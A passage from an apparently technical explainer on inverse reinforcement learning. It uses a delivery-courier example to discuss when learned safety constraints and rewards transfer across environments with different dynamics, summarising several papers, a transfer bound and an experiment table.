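Transferring the constraint in the other direction, from the light courier to the heavy one, is safer than it looks. The constraint permits positions from which the heavy courier can't stop, but a heavy courier that plans ahead will avoid them because they lead to positions the constraint forbids.

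Qadri and colleagues also argue that a constraint from a moderately agile system makes a less agile one too cautious. This doesn't seem to follow from their assumptions. To protect the flowers, the less agile courier must already stay out of its own tube. That tube contains the moderately agile system's tube, so the transferred constraint rules out nothing further.

This doesn't undermine Yue and colleagues' safety result, because a constraint that forbids too much still protects the flowers. But carrying such a constraint over to a new situation can make the courier much less useful. One remedy Qadri and colleagues propose is to collect demonstrations from systems with different abilities, learn a constraint from each, and forbid only what all of them forbid. Another is to describe the world in terms that don't depend on the system, such as "wheels on flowers", which means the same for a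 heavy courier as for a light one.

### When a learned reward carries over

Learned rewards have a similar problem when the dynamics (the probabilities of where each action leads) change. Behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to potential shaping, so the learned reward can differ from the true one in ways that make no difference there but matter elsewhere. Observing an expert with the same preferences in two sufficiently different environments can remove this ambiguity, but the proofs assume that the expert's policy is known perfectly.

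*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that a reward inferred from slightly imperfect knowledge of an expert's behaviour can fail badly in a new environment. In its example, an expert moves between two places and prefers the second. In one environment, chance alone decides where the expert goes next. In another, one action changes the odds slightly. The expert's choices are close to random in both, so the opposite reward, which is higher for the first place, explains them almost perfectly. An agent with that reward does very badly in a third environment, where actions have a large effect.

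They measure how different two environments are with an angle. In each environment, the changes to the reward that don't affect behaviour form a flat space, like a plane through the origin. The spaces for two environments always share one direction, which is adding a constant to every reward. Let $\theta$ be the smallest angle between them once we set that direction aside. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal according to the learned reward, then the loss from using it in any other environment is at most a constant times

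$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 10 makes this bound about 33 times as large. When the demonstrations come from one environment, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can guarantee a small loss only in environments with similar dynamics. The constants in their bounds tend to be large, so the theorems are more useful for choosing environments than for certifying a reward.

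One experiment used a grid where wind pushed the agent off course. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the reward learned from both experts then worked better in new conditions. These were a south wind and a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction from before.

A designer who can vary the environment can choose where to watch the expert. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method that first goes through the available environments in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. They compared it with other methods on randomly generated problems, with ten environments to learn from and 100 demonstrations in total. The table shows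 the worst loss in 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Training environments all about equally different | Some much more different than others |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing environments from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, taking turns and then choosing | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, taking turns throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
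| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Choosing environments carefully helped most when some of them were unusual. The bottom two rows show a more surprising result. With only one environment, the reward carried over worse than a copied policy, although the usual argument for IRL is that rewards carry over better. However, the features in these tests only identified individual states and actions. The tests left out much of what makes rewards transferable, because they had no features like minutes or flower beds, which would let a few weights apply to new places.

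In another test, Villin and colleagues used 100 random mazes with three possible goals. Choosing the mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes were informative because the expert wandered evenly, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary squares.

Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal, and collecting more demonstrations doesn't change it. For the courier, more trips at sites with only paths, roads and flower beds would give better weights for those. To learn the weight for a lawn, the designer needs a site where the courier could cross one.
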